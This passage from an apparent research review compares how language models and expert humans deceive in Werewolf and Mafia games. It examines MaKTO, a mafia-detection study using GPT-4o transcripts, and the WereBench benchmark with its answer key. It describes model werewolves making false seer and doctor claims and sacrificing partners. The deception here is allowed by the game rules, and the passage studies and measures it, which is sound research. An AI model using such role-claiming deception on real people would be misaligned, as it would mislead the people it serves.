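Votes would separate these abilities better. In 51 expert games that Ye and colleagues kept out of the training data, people on the village side voted for a werewolf 76.7% of the time. On the first day, with one player dead, a villager voting at random would pick a werewolf 43% of the time. Expert werewolves don't hide especially well from expert villagers. If people facing MaKTO's werewolves had voted correctly much less than 76.7% of the time, that would be good evidence that the model hides better than the people it learned from.

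Ye and colleagues also asked every person to judge whether each of the other players was human or AI, which is a separate question from whether that player was a werewolf. People judged correctly 48.9% of the time for MaKTO and 76.6% for GPT-4o. They were right 53.0% of the time for a version of MaKTO trained only to imitate experts, without the later practice in games, so most of the resemblance to humans seems to come from copying human speech.

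Players identified MaKTO as AI 48.9% of the time, which Ye and colleagues compare with the 50% expected from guessing. A better comparison would be how often players mistook real people for AI, but the published results cover only the four AI players. If players had called 20% of their human opponents AI, for example, they would have been able to tell MaKTO from a person fairly well.

### A detector reads model games and human games

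In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared separate games of Mafia played by models and by people. They had GPT-4o play 35 games, each with two mafia members and eight bystanders. The human games came from an existing dataset of paid online workers, with 28 left after the researchers discarded 16 that people hadn't played properly. GPT-4-Turbo was given each transcript without the players' roles and predicted which two players were the mafia. The researchers took inaccurate predictions as a sign that the mafia had deceived well.

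They repeated the test on transcripts cut off after each day. The table gives the number of games in which the detector named at least one mafia member, calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the chance of doing so in a ten-player game by guessing at random among the players the mafia has not killed at night.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Random guess |
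|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 52% |

Across all transcripts, the detector succeeded in 52% of the model cases and 59% of the human ones. It named both mafia members in 8% and 13% of cases, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, and that this holds regardless of the day. However, the result reverses on Day 4, though only 17 games lasted that long.

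The paper reports no significance test. The gap of about 6 points would have a standard error of about 7 even if every transcript came from a separate game, and the same game appears up to four times. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier and accounts for about 2.5 points of the gap. After Day 1, the detector did worse than random guessing on the model games. This could be because GPT-4o's mafia blended in or because the detector had no useful information.

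Model games also produced much longer transcripts than human games. A model game averaged 269 messages of 110 words, or nearly 30,000 words, while a human game averaged 73 messages of six words, or about 430 words. Kao and colleagues reject the idea that the long transcripts overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also bring more votes and night victims, which narrow down the suspects even if the detector follows the conversation badly.

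People sometimes say far more than six words in this game. The experts' speeches in Ye and colleagues' data average about 145 tokens (words or parts of words), because each player gets one uninterrupted turn. Kao and colleagues compared models with people typing in a timed chat, so their result is better read as a comparison with hurried strangers than with people in general.

The detector may also judge people and models differently, because it has presumably seen human Mafia games in its training data and learned the usual giveaways, which GPT-4o may not share. Ten copies of GPT-4o also sound alike, whatever their roles. Models were unreliable judges in other studies as well. In Agarwal and colleagues' games, the other players flagged the seer's statements as deceptive slightly more often than the werewolves' (61.8% against 60.1%). The 12 models that Kang and colleagues tested correctly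 judged people's statements about their own roles only 16% of the time on average in novices' games and 25% in experienced players' games, partly because the models tended to call everything neutral.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about false role claims. Its game has only mafia and bystanders, so nobody can pose as the seer. Kao and colleagues define everything a mafia member says as a lie, so at most they measured how well players passed as bystanders and cast suspicion on others.

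Rewriting both sets of games as neutral summaries before running the detector could remove the difference in style. Another research team has already rewritten televised games this way.

### Televised players as the answer key

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, built a test called WereBench from more than 80 games of the televised Werewolf programme *Panda Kill*, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Annotators marked decisive moments involving the best player on the winning side. For each moment, a model receives the public record up to that point and chooses among nine descriptions of what to do or believe. The correct answer is based on what that player did, and random guessing would score 11%.

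Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer 72% of the time, GPT-5 60% and GPT-5-nano 32%. On the questions about deception, they scored 70%, 53% and 23%. Song and colleagues say these questions test both spotting lies and maintaining a disguise, but their instructions for writing the questions cover only spotting lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro also generated the questions and the wrong answers, which may have helped it get the top score.

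The models did best on the speech questions when they took the place of werewolves and seers. Song and colleagues think the clearer cues of these roles make persuasive speeches easier to produce. But a model that can pick a good lie from a list of nine may not be able to invent one and keep it up for three days. The scores also don't measure how often a model would choose to claim a false role, and Song and colleagues don't count how often the televised players did.

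Their examples are still useful because they show what very good human werewolves say. In one, Player 10 claims to be the seer and reports that Player 7 is a werewolf. Player 7 is in fact a werewolf whose special role lets him kill twice a night when his partners are gone, but he claims to be the guard. In this variant, a werewolf can also blow himself up, which ends the day at once. Player 7 argues that if he had the special role, a partner would already have blown himself up and the team would have killed Player 11. Since this hasn't happened, he says, he must be the guard.

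According to the answer key, the denial was also an order for his partner to blow himself up now, and it pointed out Players 10 and 11, the seer and the real guard, as the people to kill.

Another question puts the model in a position like Taylor's in the Kaggle game, as the last werewolf on the fourth day, facing a witch, a guard and one villager. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose to pose as a villager and attack the witch for poisoning the wrong player. It called newly claiming to be the witch or the guard suicidal, whereas Taylor won by falsely claiming to be the doctor. An important difference is that the real witch had already revealed herself in this question, while Taylor spoke before the real doctor did.

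### Tactic by tactic

Models have used most of the human tactics at least once. The table shows examples side by side but not how common the tactics are, which nobody has measured in a comparable way.

| Tactic | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a villager | Common among experts, according to Okada and Ito | Common; Deep Wolf's only role claim in its printed game |
| False seer claim | Werewolves in the expert games of Ye and colleagues, unprompted | Grok-4, after an accusation |
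| False doctor or guard claim | The human winner in *Helmsman of the Masses?*; Player 7 on television | Gemini 3 Pro, after an accusation |
| Two partners claiming different power roles | Players 4 and 5 in an expert game, probably partners | No example in the games described here |
| Voting against a partner | Experts suspect it with three werewolves | Repeated in Foaster's games with two |
| Giving a partner orders in a public speech | Player 7 on television | No example in the games described here |
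| Openly joining the werewolves | The betrayer in Deep Wolf's game | No example in the games described here |
| A villager falsely claiming to be the seer | A televised player | The hard-coded bot in the AGI-thon |

False seer claims by models and human experts differ most clearly in timing. In the two expert games that Ye and colleagues print at length, the false seers spoke first and second on the first day, before anyone had accused them. Grok-4 claimed to be the seer only after the real seer had named it. The experts may be bolder, but the rules of their games also favour an early claim. Their nine-player version has three werewolves, so the team still has two after losing one. Foaster's teams have only two, and the village there learns the role of anyone it votes out. Xu and colleagues' agent also wrote an unprompted seer claim among its candidate speeches, in a game where roles stay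 hidden.

Models seem to back up one false role claim with another less often than human players do. In one expert human game, a player falsely claimed to be the witch and announced a vote against the player whom the false seer had just accused. When Bob, played by Grok-4, posed as the seer, his partner Hugo backed him without claiming a role. A second role claim would have made the accusation look better supported, but it wasn't necessary with four players left.

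Model werewolves may sacrifice their partners more readily than experienced human players do. In the seven-player expert game, which has two werewolves, Player 6 dismisses as nonsense the idea that a werewolf might have turned on his partner. Werewolves in Foaster's games do this, also in teams of two. Player 6 is only one person, and Xu and colleagues list sacrifice as a strategy for their own two-werewolf game. Still, if experienced players think a werewolf team loses too much by this move in small games, model werewolves may be using it too readily. Or they may have found that it works against villages made up of other models.

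Player 7's order to his partner has no counterpart in the model games, where werewolves plan together at night and mostly keep those plans out of their speeches. The difference may come from the rules again, since most versions that models play don't let a werewolf end the day by blowing himself up. A researcher could also easily miss such a message. Song and colleagues knew what Player 7 meant because the show's host explains the players' motives after each game. For models, the nearest substitute for that explanation is their private reasoning.

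Model villagers may differ from human villagers as much as model werewolves differ from human ones. One of Song and colleagues' questions concerns a televised game in which a plain villager falsely claimed to be the seer while the real seer was also playing. The high share of false role statements in One Night games between experienced players also suggests that people on the village side lie freely. The self-labels of model villagers in WOLF and *Triadic Werewolf* disagree too much to show whether models do the same. When villagers often claim false roles, a werewolf can do so more safely, because the village can't treat every exposed lie as proof of guilt.
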